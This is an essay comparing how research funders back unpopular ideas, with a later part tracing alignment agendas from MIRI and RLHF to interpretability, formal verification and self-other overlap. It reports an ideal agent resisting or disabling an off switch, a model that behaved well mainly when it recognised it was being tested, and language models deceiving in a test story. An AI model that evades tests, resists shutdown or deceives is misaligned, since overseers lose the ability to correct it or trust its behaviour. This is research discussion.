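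For about three years after appointment, the investigators' output was similar to the prize winners'. It began to exceed theirs only after four or five years, so a funder that judged the programme after three would have seen no benefit.

The comparison would be stronger if it used scientists the institute almost appointed, but Azoulay and colleagues had no data on them. Before their appointments, the investigators already averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Weighting corrects for such recorded differences, but the institute's judges also studied candidates' plans in depth and may have seen promise that the data didn't capture. The blog Nintil compares the problem to choosing fund managers by past returns. Some of the prize winners with matching records may have been lucky, in which case their results would have declined whoever funded them.

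Nintil also points out that a simpler before-and-after comparison in the same study gives a gain in top papers of about 43%, not 97%. Azoulay and colleagues prefer the larger figure because the investigators had been doing unusually well just before their appointments, which makes the simpler method unreliable. Neither figure separates the effect of the programme's rules from the effect of its money. Hughes investigators had generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists.

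The NIH's own version of the idea, the Director's Pioneer Award, has a better comparison group. It gives selected scientists about $700,000 a year for five years. An evaluation that Nintil reviews used citations and 94 experts' ratings of 1,923 papers to compare 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 with several other groups, including unsuccessful finalists. The winners did about as well as Hughes investigators and better than the finalists, though the finalists had slightly weaker citation records to begin with. The same money spent on randomly chosen standard grants would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most cases, more total citations. About 80% of the unsuccessful applicants pursued their ideas at least in part, so some of the work the award funded would have happened without it.

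Both programmes choose scientists who have already done well. A Hughes candidate needed a tenured or tenure-track post and a major paper published without a mentor, and an NIH grant helped. Karikó would have had little chance in 1995. These awards give successful scientists freedom to work on unpopular ideas, but do much less for someone whose idea has already damaged their career.

### Letting one informed person decide

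The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, gives this freedom to its staff. Congress modelled it on DARPA, and like DARPA it hires technical experts as programme directors for about three years. Each director sets a technical target, invites proposals and recommends which to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. Outside experts score the proposals, but directors can ignore the scores. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) counts this autonomy among the features that can help the agency succeed but don't guarantee success.

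Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used the review scores to work out what a conventional panel would have chosen. They examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and 165 finished projects. About 55% of the finished projects would not have been funded if the agency had funded the same number of proposals by taking the highest-scoring ones on each list.

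The directors still took reviewers' scores into account. Each extra point in a proposal's average score, on a five-point scale, raised its chance of funding by about 19 percentage points. Among proposals with the same average, directors tended to choose those that divided the reviewers. They particularly liked proposals with one very high score, and a very low score from another reviewer did little to deter them. They also favoured proposals that reviewers had called "creative". That result is less secure, because Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words, and there was about a one-in-seven chance that at least one would show such a strong link by luck.

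Projects with low average scores did about as well as the others in producing publications, patent applications and commercial steps such as private investment. But the estimates are very imprecise. The low-scoring projects were 2.6 percentage points more likely to lead to a patent application, with a margin of error of about 23 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a large difference in either direction.

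A bigger problem is that nobody tracked the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected. The agency gave up those projects to fund the low-scoring ones, so they are the most important comparison. The results also cover at most six years, whereas energy systems take decades to change. Kearney, an investor with a firm that supports some of the companies ARPA-E funded, may have a conflict of interest.

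ARPA-E's directors read the proposals, the reviewers' comments and the applicants' replies, and they knew what else they were funding. That is much more information than a single high score, which did not predict citations in Wang's study of rejected conference papers. We would therefore learn little from the directors' success or failure about a rule that acts on one reviewer's score.

Staff who can award grants without outside review may make little use of that power. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its programme directors award Small Grants for Exploratory Research in this way. They could spend up to 5% of the agency's operating budget on these grants, but a 2001 review found that they were spending about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, suspect that the agency didn't reward directors for taking risks. Another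 possible reason is that many of the staff they interviewed thought the ordinary reviews already allowed enough risk.

Wagner and Alexander evaluated the programme's 4,972 grants under a contract with the NSF. Using citations, interviews and a survey that 80% of grantees answered, they linked more than 10% of the grants to transformative results. One grant supported early work on reading DNA by passing it through a tiny pore, an idea no refereed paper had yet proposed. The work led to a new approach to sequencing and an active research community.

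The evaluation had no control group, and it relied partly on grantees and NSF staff to identify the successes. The share of SGER projects judged transformative was higher than the figure of about 3% that the National Academies had expected for high-risk projects. Wagner and Alexander conclude from this that the directors were still being cautious, but a looser definition of "transformative" would also produce a higher figure. Their survey is better evidence of caution. Only about a quarter of grantees said that fear that reviewers would find their idea too risky, too new, too controversial or contrary to accepted thinking was extremely important in their decision to apply, so most SGER grants probably weren't contrarian bets.

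The small grants seem to have helped ideas reach the point where reviewers would accept them. Among grantees known to have followed up with an ordinary proposal, 73% had won funding by the time of the survey. The success rate for ordinary proposals as a whole was much lower, at less than a third of the 76% rate for SGER applications in 2005. Part of the difference is presumably because researchers with disappointing results didn't apply again.

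SGER applications were also only a few pages long, and most followed a conversation with a director. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites studies estimating that a full proposal takes 25 to 50 days to write. If one in five is funded, applicants together spend 125 to 250 days for each award, which would be far too much work for SGER grants, which averaged less than $60,000.

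The NSF replaced SGER with two programmes. One of them, EAGER, now offers up to $400,000 over two years, according to Monmouth University. The Good Science Project has proposed appointing managers whose only job would be to make small, fast grants. This would directly address the underspending, because they would have no safer programme to spend their time on.

### Fourteen discoveries, by the founder's count

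Venture Research has the most impressive success rate. The oil company BP ran it from 1980 to 1993 to support scientists with radical ideas, and it funded 37 groups for about £20 million, including overheads. In *Innovative Science*, a 2015 letter to *The Times*, Braben, Allen and colleagues credit the programme with at least 14 major discoveries and say that peer review had rejected all but possibly one of the groups.

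Donald Braben, the letter's lead signatory, had run the programme, and his former deputy also signed. The letter doesn't list the 14 discoveries, explain what makes one major, or compare the groups with similar scientists whom BP turned down. If the count is right, 38% of the groups made a major discovery, nearly four times the proportion of SGER grants with transformative results. But BP funded whole groups at an average of about £540,000 each, and the two organisations, which each counted their own successes, may have used very different standards.

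Rejection by peer review is also weaker evidence of unpopularity than it seems. According to the letter, British funding agencies approve about 25% of applications. At that rate, nearly every scientist who applies several times gets rejected at least once, including those with conventional ideas.

Braben's record is still a reason to try the method again, with someone else counting the successes. The letter itself says that finding people to lead such programmes will be difficult. Notes by Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division for more than twenty years, show how much work this kind of judgement takes. In the notes, which Nintil quotes, he told his officers to visit scientists in their laboratories and homes, and to build confidential relationships with many shrewd researchers who would speak frankly about younger colleagues. He also told them to fund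 only candidates of unquestioned excellence. An officer following that advice might discover an unknown talent but would probably turn down someone those researchers thought misguided.

### Rules that don't require agreement

Since 2017 the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme a decisive vote, which guarantees funding for one proposal per round. Such a vote could usually save some proposals that would otherwise be rejected. In four sections of a Swiss funding competition that Wang describes, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the level needed for funding.

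Carter Bloch and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed grantees of the Villum programme, and Wang reports that they examined how grantees perceived risk. Such evidence can show whether scientists felt free to try something uncertain, but not whether the decisive vote found better projects than the panel's next choices, because the grantees don't know what else the money could have funded.

The NSF may provide better evidence. Its technology directorate described a golden ticket in 2023, and in September 2026 the agency announced an Office of Metascience (metascience is the study of how science works). The agency's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposes golden-ticket trials but, Wang notes, no evaluation of their outcomes. To add one, the NSF could ask reviewers which proposals they would use their tickets on, then draw lots to decide which tickets to honour. It could fund the panel's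 runners-up in place of the tickets that lose the draw, and follow all the projects, including any that go ahead without NSF money.

Other rules would directly reward disagreement among reviewers. Mirabal and Contreras (2012), in *A dispersion-driven method for grant and proposal allocation*, suggested giving 80% of funds to the proposals with the highest average scores and 20% to those with the most widely spread scores. They hoped this would encourage bolder applications and relieve reviewers of the pressure to inflate their scores. Nobody has tested the scheme. It would reward a proposal for one hostile reviewer as readily as for one enthusiastic reviewer.

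Funders can run a partial lottery without identifying which kind of disagreement is informative. In one of its schemes, the Health Research Council of New Zealand chooses at random among the applications left after reviewers have removed the weaker ones. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the British Academy and the Novo Nordisk Foundation also allow random draws, including to settle ties, according to Franzoni and Veugelers. Applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured randomisation by about two to one. In surveys elsewhere, scientists have said they would accept a lottery after peer review but not instead of it.

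There is good evidence that drawing lots near the cut-off would lose little information. Graves and colleagues (2011), whose study Wang summarises, resampled reviewers' scores for 2,705 Australian applications to see how different reviewers might have changed the results. Of the 620 funded grants, 59% would have missed out on funding in some of the resamples. Only 9% of all applications were funded in every resample.

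Lotteries help unpopular proposals only if those proposals reach the draw. Suppose a panel ranks 100 applications and has money for 20. It funds the top ten and draws the other ten winners from those ranked 11th to 30th. The lottery gives an unusual proposal ranked 28th an even chance of funding, where a strict ranking would give it none. A proposal ranked 60th because most of the panel thinks it misguided still has no chance. A lower threshold would let it into the draw, but would also let in a lot of poor work.

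The evidence that partial lotteries favour novel research comes from simulations, and Franzoni and Veugelers say the impact of these lotteries is still being tested. Lotteries also save less effort than they might seem to, because applicants still have to write proposals good enough to pass the first review.

### Rival approaches and early tests

DARPA often funds competing solutions to the same problem at once and gives more money to those that meet agreed targets. Britain's ARIA and Germany's SPRIN-D have adopted similar methods. The internet and satellite navigation, which supporters of the model often cite, are selected successes. DARPA also ran Strategic Computing, whose expert systems fell far short of their goals.

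Funding rival approaches at the same time works best when they share a goal but would fail for different reasons. If five approaches each have a 10% chance of working and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one works is about 41%. If all five depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance may be barely above 10%.

ARPA-E's programme on batteries for electric vehicles met the first condition fairly well. It aimed for a battery system costing at most $250 per kilowatt-hour, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200. The agency funded new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs that didn't use lithium, so one could fail without the others failing. A director can see when a proposal with a mediocre score is the only one taking a certain approach, but reviewers usually can't, because half of them saw six proposals or fewer.

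Franzoni and Veugelers point out that a funder of basic research will struggle to tell whether projects with entirely different aims are likely to fail together. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) think the "ARPA model" suits research with a practical mission on young technologies whose progress has not yet begun to speed up.

*Staged funding* starts with a small grant and gives larger ones only if the project passes agreed tests. How well it works depends on how good the first test is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a funder has $10 million and that 2% of the ideas it receives are right. Testing an idea costs $100,000, and finishing the project costs another $900,000. If the funder pays for ten complete projects without testing first, it can expect 0.2 successes. If it tests first, and 80% of right ideas and 20% of wrong ones pass, it can test about 34 ideas, finish the seven or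 so that pass, and expect about 0.55 successes, nearly three times as many.

If only 30% of the right ideas pass, the expected number falls to 0.21, and staging gains almost nothing. A pass rate that low is quite possible for unpopular ideas, because their early versions often fail. In 1995, Karikó's mRNA would have failed a test of whether it could treat a patient but passed a test of whether it could make cells produce a protein. The first stage should therefore test the next uncertain step rather than the final application.

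Franzoni and Veugelers say that staged funding suits projects that can start small, with quick tests or clear milestones. They say such projects are the exception in the natural sciences, where much research needs expensive equipment. They think this is probably why science funders have made little use of staging.

Staging also conflicts with the commitment that Manso recommends. Nintil describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) in which the best way to get breakthroughs is to start many projects and stop the unpromising ones early. But the model assumes a fixed supply of ideas, and Nintil objects that scientists who expect a funder to stop projects early may never propose the slow ones it most wants. A funder could reduce the conflict by agreeing the test and its date in advance, then leaving the scientists alone until then.

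### Ranking the rules by their evidence

The table starts with the rule that has the strongest evidence behind it.

| Rule | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Long grants with a lenient first review | Hughes investigators against similar prize winners, over about a decade | Investigators may have been better scientists to begin with, and had more money |
| Choice by one informed person | ARPA-E's low-scoring projects against its other projects | Short-term results, and none for the proposals that directors refused |
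| Partial lotteries | Studies of how unreliable rankings are near the cut-off, and simulations | Effect on research results still under test |
| Parallel and staged funding | Models, and long use at DARPA | No comparison with other ways of spending the same money |
| Golden tickets | Simulations and studies of grantees' perceptions | No advantage over a lottery in Wang's citation test |

SGER and Venture Research add little to the case for letting one person choose what to fund, since neither had a comparison group. Golden tickets rank last because the only test of their central assumption against later results contradicted it, though that test measured average citations rather than rare breakthroughs.

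Even the best evidence has limited relevance to contrarian bets. The Hughes study is about scientists who were already successful, and ARPA-E's reviewers scored proposals without saying how likely they thought the underlying ideas were to be right.

Partial lotteries could move up the table fastest because every draw already creates the fair comparison needed to test the novelty penalty. A funder that tracked both winners and losers would learn what its money achieved for proposals near the threshold, but nothing about those its reviewers had kept out of the draw.

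## What became of unpopular directions in AI alignment

AI alignment has had unpopular directions too, but their record is weaker evidence than the history of ulcers or mRNA. No alignment agenda has passed a test as clear as Marshall's ulcer trial, because nobody can yet try one on a system far more capable than the people overseeing it. For now, an agenda can prove right only in a weaker sense, if its predictions come true, other researchers adopt it, or its methods work on current models. An agenda can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

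### Ideal agents and human feedback

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did some of the earliest technical work on alignment. In the mid-2010s its researchers wanted a mathematical theory of ideal agents, meaning agents that always choose the action that best serves their goals. They expected very capable AI systems to behave much like ideal agents, however people built them, and doubted that anyone could make such a system safe without first understanding ideal agents.

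Even an off switch is hard to design for an ideal agent. Suppose the agent expects to score 10 if it keeps working and 0 if someone switches it off. It will try to keep people away from the switch. If its designers raise the score for a shutdown to 20, it will press the switch itself. If they set the score at exactly 10, the agent won't prefer either outcome, but it will also have no reason to keep the switch working and may disconnect it for a trivial gain. Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI described this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found no satisfactory solution.

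A year later, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published MIRI's best-known result. *Logical Induction* shows how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The method runs a market in which computer programs bet on the statements, and the prices serve as the probabilities. It sets these prices so that no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This was an advance in mathematics, but the method needs far too much computation for practical use.

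Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried something much more practical in 2017. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one closer to what they wanted. A neural network then learned to score clips so that the scores predicted people's choices:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. The robot then practised whatever earned high scores. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make.

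Most machine-learning researchers at the time gave little thought to alignment. Among the few who worked on it full time, MIRI's theoretical work was one of the leading agendas, and training on human feedback was a newer, less established one. Their positions reversed within about five years. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT came out later that year, and the industry adopted the method.

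MIRI still had money when it lost this contest. Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, gave it $500,000 in 2016 even though its reviewers were mostly unimpressed. It gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years in 2017, partly because one respected outside researcher admired *Logical Induction*. In 2020 MIRI reported that it was largely disappointed with the research it had begun in 2017. It eventually gave up on its own agenda but never accepted the majority's. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

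The widespread adoption of training on human feedback doesn't show that the majority was right about long-term safety. It makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, so companies would have wanted it anyway. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the theorist John Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company, "Sam", choosing between two safety thinkers, "Eliezer" and "Paul". Sam picks Paul's view because, interpreted loosely, it lets the company keep racing. The names point to OpenAI's Sam Altman, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano. Wentworth offers no evidence that any company chose this way, but the incentive he describes is obvious enough.

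MIRI's warnings have held up better than its research programme. Its researchers worried that training would produce systems that behave well mainly when someone is checking. In 2025, Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of its existing alignment tests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. This supports the worry, though someone could have had it without MIRI's mathematics.

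### From neurons to autoencoders and back

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from what happens inside it. Around 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata did this one neuron at a time, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. Some neurons made sense, but one well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In one small model, one neuron was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. By October 2023 Anthropic (2023) had concluded that individual neurons were not natural units for human understanding.

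The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping patterns. For example, two neurons can store three concepts if the first sets them to (1, 0), the second to (−0.5, 0.87) and the third to (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart when drawn as arrows. To check for the first concept, a later part of the network multiplies the two neurons' values by 1 and 0 and adds the results. The total is 1 if the first concept is present and −0.5 if one of the others is, so the network only has to ignore negative totals. This works well if the concepts rarely occur together, since two at once each register at half strength. But someone looking at the first neuron alone would see it react to three unrelated things.

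A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It turns the model's internal values into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original values from that list. Its training minimises

(error in the rebuilt values)² + λ × (sum of the features' strengths)

where λ sets how heavily to penalise active features. With luck each feature then matches one concept, as three features would in the example. The method looked promising enough that the announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper, described the next obstacle as one of engineering rather than science. Hundreds of people now work in the field, compared with a handful five years earlier.

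Some insiders had doubts early on. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing a model's activations at a single layer with a good autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought outsiders missed this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

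In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested autoencoders on a practical task, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They compared them with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal values with weights fitted to labelled examples. The team trained both methods on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of other kinds, some of which used unfamiliar tricks for getting round a model's safety training. The probe was nearly perfect. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. About twenty features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do better.

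Smith and colleagues found this disheartening but wouldn't have changed course because of it alone. Other groups were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods did as well as autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had seemed promising, such as finding faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, finding a convincing use for them should not be so hard. They gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and guessed that the field had over-invested in them.

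By December 2025 the DeepMind team had also stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and was working on narrower safety problems where it could measure progress. Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with its leader, Neel Nanda, by saying that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was probably dead. Dan Hendrycks, a sceptic, commented that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He had held these doubts since at least 2021, when they led him to leave interpretability out of a list of open safety problems.

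A few researchers had kept studying neurons all this time. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) showed that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with autoencoder features. The idea became famous that October through *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay by Cammarata, who had helped persuade the field that neurons were a muddle. He was by then at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

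Cammarata now thinks he and his colleagues misread the evidence. The cat and car neuron was detecting a V shape that both have. The last layer of InceptionV1 was messy because of flaws in the network's design, and weak tools made it look worse. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later design improvements, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, up from almost none before. Neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs often started with one job and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

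Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron, and the two sides can mean different things. The best comparable figure from his 2023 project at OpenAI was 1.7%. He warns that the 90% depends on how strictly one defines a single job and how many weak responses one counts.

Two teams soon published more careful measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire paper that Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a newer Qwen model. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used these to tell whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.

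The other team worked at Anthropic, which had invested in Goodfire in 2025 and had done more than anyone to move the field away from neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but it added the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

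Critics mostly object to how much people have read into this work. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata himself agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far.

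A more specific problem is that larger models can use more neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons a model needed for each piece of text rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which seems encouraging for Goodfire, but the number still rose because the largest model has so many more neurons. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, somebody still has to work out what 286,000 of them are doing together.

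Superposition may also occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks networks do compress concepts in the shared channel that carries information between layers, where space is tighter. If so, the old theory and the new one are both partly right.

Neurons haven't yet clearly outperformed other methods on the kind of practical test where autoencoders did worse. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did about as well as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour and helped auditors find hidden behaviours, all without the need to train an extra network.

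In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's main interpretability team had shifted from trying to fully explain networks to work that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers learn less by reading it. Goodfire has commercial reasons to be more hopeful. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

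Neurons went from the obvious thing to study to a minority interest and back in about six years. Researchers had treated the faults of an early version as evidence against the whole approach, as they had with single-layer perceptrons. In 2024, a funder could have paid someone very little to retrain InceptionV1 with a better design. The funder would have had reason to do so even without believing neurons would win, because much of the field's confidence rested on a few old examples.

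### Proofs about software and proofs about minds

Testing an AI system covers only the situations somebody thought to try, whereas a proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues explained that such a proof would require researchers to supply a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in and an exact statement of what counts as safe. A verifier would then check that the AI's actions stay safe in that model.

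Researchers have proved some properties of small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to check networks designed to stop drones colliding. Each network had 300 neurons that could be on or off, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so Reluplex had to rule out most of them in groups. Today's language models are much larger, and their requirements are harder to specify. Engineers can write "turn if another aircraft is this close" as an inequality, but nobody knows how to write "don't mislead the user" that way.

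Critics doubted the world model most of all. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of bodies, societies or machines detailed enough to prove that an AI's actions won't hurt anyone. Proofs were also slow to write. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, had taken 20 person-years.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the idea anyway, with £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple. It focused on bounded tasks that engineers can already model fairly well, such as running an electricity network. The plan was for AI to do much of the work. A short, well-understood program can check every step of a proof, so people can rely on the proof without trusting the system that wrote it.

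That expectation now looks well supported. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The report appeared in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, a post listed on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page.

The proofs concern ordinary software, so they are not evidence about how Claude or any other large neural network will behave. Engineers can define exactly what a piece of software should do and check it without a model of people or societies, so this work avoided both of the hard problems that Dickson and others had raised. The result still matters for alignment because verified software would make the computers that run AI systems harder to attack. It also means that the effort of writing proofs is no longer a reason to dismiss the whole agenda. Anyone who in 2024 gave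 guarantees a 5% chance of working, mainly because of that effort, should now raise the estimate, though people who doubted them because nobody can define harm have much less reason to change their minds.

### Looking for neglected ideas on purpose

AE Studio, a software consultancy in Los Angeles, tries to find good alignment ideas that others have overlooked. It builds prototypes of them and lends engineers to theorists who need them. It pays for some of this from its commercial work. It has also invited suggestions from outsiders and offered small prizes for the best. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the effort employs the equivalent of about 15 full-time people.

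The studio particularly wants methods with a "negative alignment tax", which make a model both safer and more capable. Such methods would spread easily, but they are also the ones companies have the most reason to develop without help. An idea that makes models safer but less capable is more likely to need outside funding, and the studio's preference would tend to exclude it.

Self-other overlap is AE Studio's best-known project. It draws on neuroscience findings that people's brains respond in partly similar ways to their own experiences and to other people's, a similarity that may be connected with empathy. To deceive someone, a system has to track the difference between what it knows and what that person knows. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the studio wondered whether a model would deceive less if it represented itself and others more similarly.

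They gave language models pairs of sentences that were the same except that one was about "you" and the other about someone else. For each pair they recorded the model's internal values at one layer, then adjusted the model to make this quantity smaller:

average of (value for "you" − value for the other person)²

The training included no mention of honesty. To test its effect, the researchers told each model that Bob wanted to steal one of two objects, that the model would rather lose the cheaper one, and that Bob had asked which room held the more expensive one. A deceptive model would send Bob to the wrong room. Mistral 7B, the smallest of the three models, did so 73.6% of the time before the training and 17.2% after it. The other two, with 27 and 78 billion parameters, deceived Bob every time before the training, and 9.3% and 2.7% of the time after it, respectively. The training only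 slightly reduced the models' general abilities.

These are large effects for a method that takes so little compute, and the smallest model could run on a hobbyist's computer. But the story is artificial, and the change could have less interesting explanations. The training may have made the model worse at tracking who wanted what, so that it just answered the question about the rooms. The "honest" answer also isn't clearly better, since it helps a burglar. Overseers are mainly concerned about a model that hides its own aims from them over a long period, and a one-question story is little evidence about that. Too much of this training could also make an assistant less useful, because it has to distinguish its own situation from the user's.

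The evidence for self-other overlap still comes mainly from the people who proposed it. The two other papers that Shallow Review lists for AE Studio are instead about the internal dynamics of language models and their reports of subjective experience. Self-other overlap was neglected rather than rejected. An obvious next step would be for a sceptical group to try it on the models researchers have deliberately trained to keep secrets. AE Studio accepts that some ideas are neglected for good reason, and one promising prototype isn't enough to estimate how many other neglected ideas fall into that group.

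### Whether the field rewards easy problems

Wentworth thinks the usual way of judging such projects is part of the problem. He compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He explains this mainly by selection. In his example, Alice, a new researcher, spends a few months on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the sensors its overseers rely on have been fooled. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue so that a person can judge between them. He has some small results to show, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, without anyone having to decide that his problem is more important.

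As an invented example, suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 80% of the first group and 20% of the second give up. After two years, 2 people are left on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones, so 94% of the remaining field works on easy problems. That share would be the same whether the easy problems were vital or useless, so an agenda's popularity is poor evidence of its value. Wentworth says that under this model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

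Wentworth also thinks people flinch away from hard problems. In another of his examples, Carol wonders whether she could do without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and within seconds turns back to something easier, a choice she can always justify afterwards. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, who he says can see ways to start where others see none, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the current field.

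The selection argument is much better than the remedy. Wentworth openly declines to argue in this essay that popular work is useless, and refers readers elsewhere for that. His evidence about physicists is his own experience of who seems to make headway, but researchers can feel they have a foothold without solving the problem. MIRI gave up despite having plenty of mathematical talent and a community of its own.

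Sparse autoencoders fit Wentworth's account surprisingly well, though. Researchers could always publish a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Nanda and colleagues admit that their team spent much of 2024 pursuing such gains and learned far less than it should have. Their solution was to choose concrete tests with a clear result, which they call proxy tasks. Success on a good proxy task should also make the team believe it is closer to its larger goal. This episode is also the strongest practical reply to Wentworth, because an empirical test caught the mistake. People working only on theory can spend years on the wrong problem without a test that would reveal it.

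Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in a reply to the same post that whole areas of the field no longer even aspire to solve alignment. He doubted that anyone can plan a fundamental discovery by asking how it will pay off, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have foreseen what theirs would lead to. He said the field's founders, at MIRI and elsewhere, had mostly given up too, but at least knew what they had given up on. He later clarified that he was not mainly criticising DeepMind's interpretability work.

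Rohin Shah of DeepMind answered that many researchers do believe modest improvements can greatly reduce the risk, and that most progress in the world happens this way. Another commenter did not expect anything to "solve" alignment and thought a big paradigm change might help even more or might waste a lot of time. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also produced the dangerous AI systems.

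Shah's reply is convincing if the risk comes in many pieces that researchers can reduce one at a time, but not if the modest methods all share one central difficulty, such as a model that can recognise and fool every test. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 episode partly supports both sides. A standard test failed as the pessimists had feared, and a fairly simple interpretability method partly repaired it during ordinary product testing. But the model hadn't learned to hide the signal that the method relied on, and Wentworth is worried about a model that has.

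## How alignment funders choose and how they could weigh an unpopular direction

Alignment funders have to choose between agendas before anyone knows whether Wentworth or Shah is right. They have several times as much money as they had two years ago, and more than half of it comes from one organisation.

### Who has the money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

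Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what thirteen funders, including Manifund, gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it finds projects |
|---|---|---|---|
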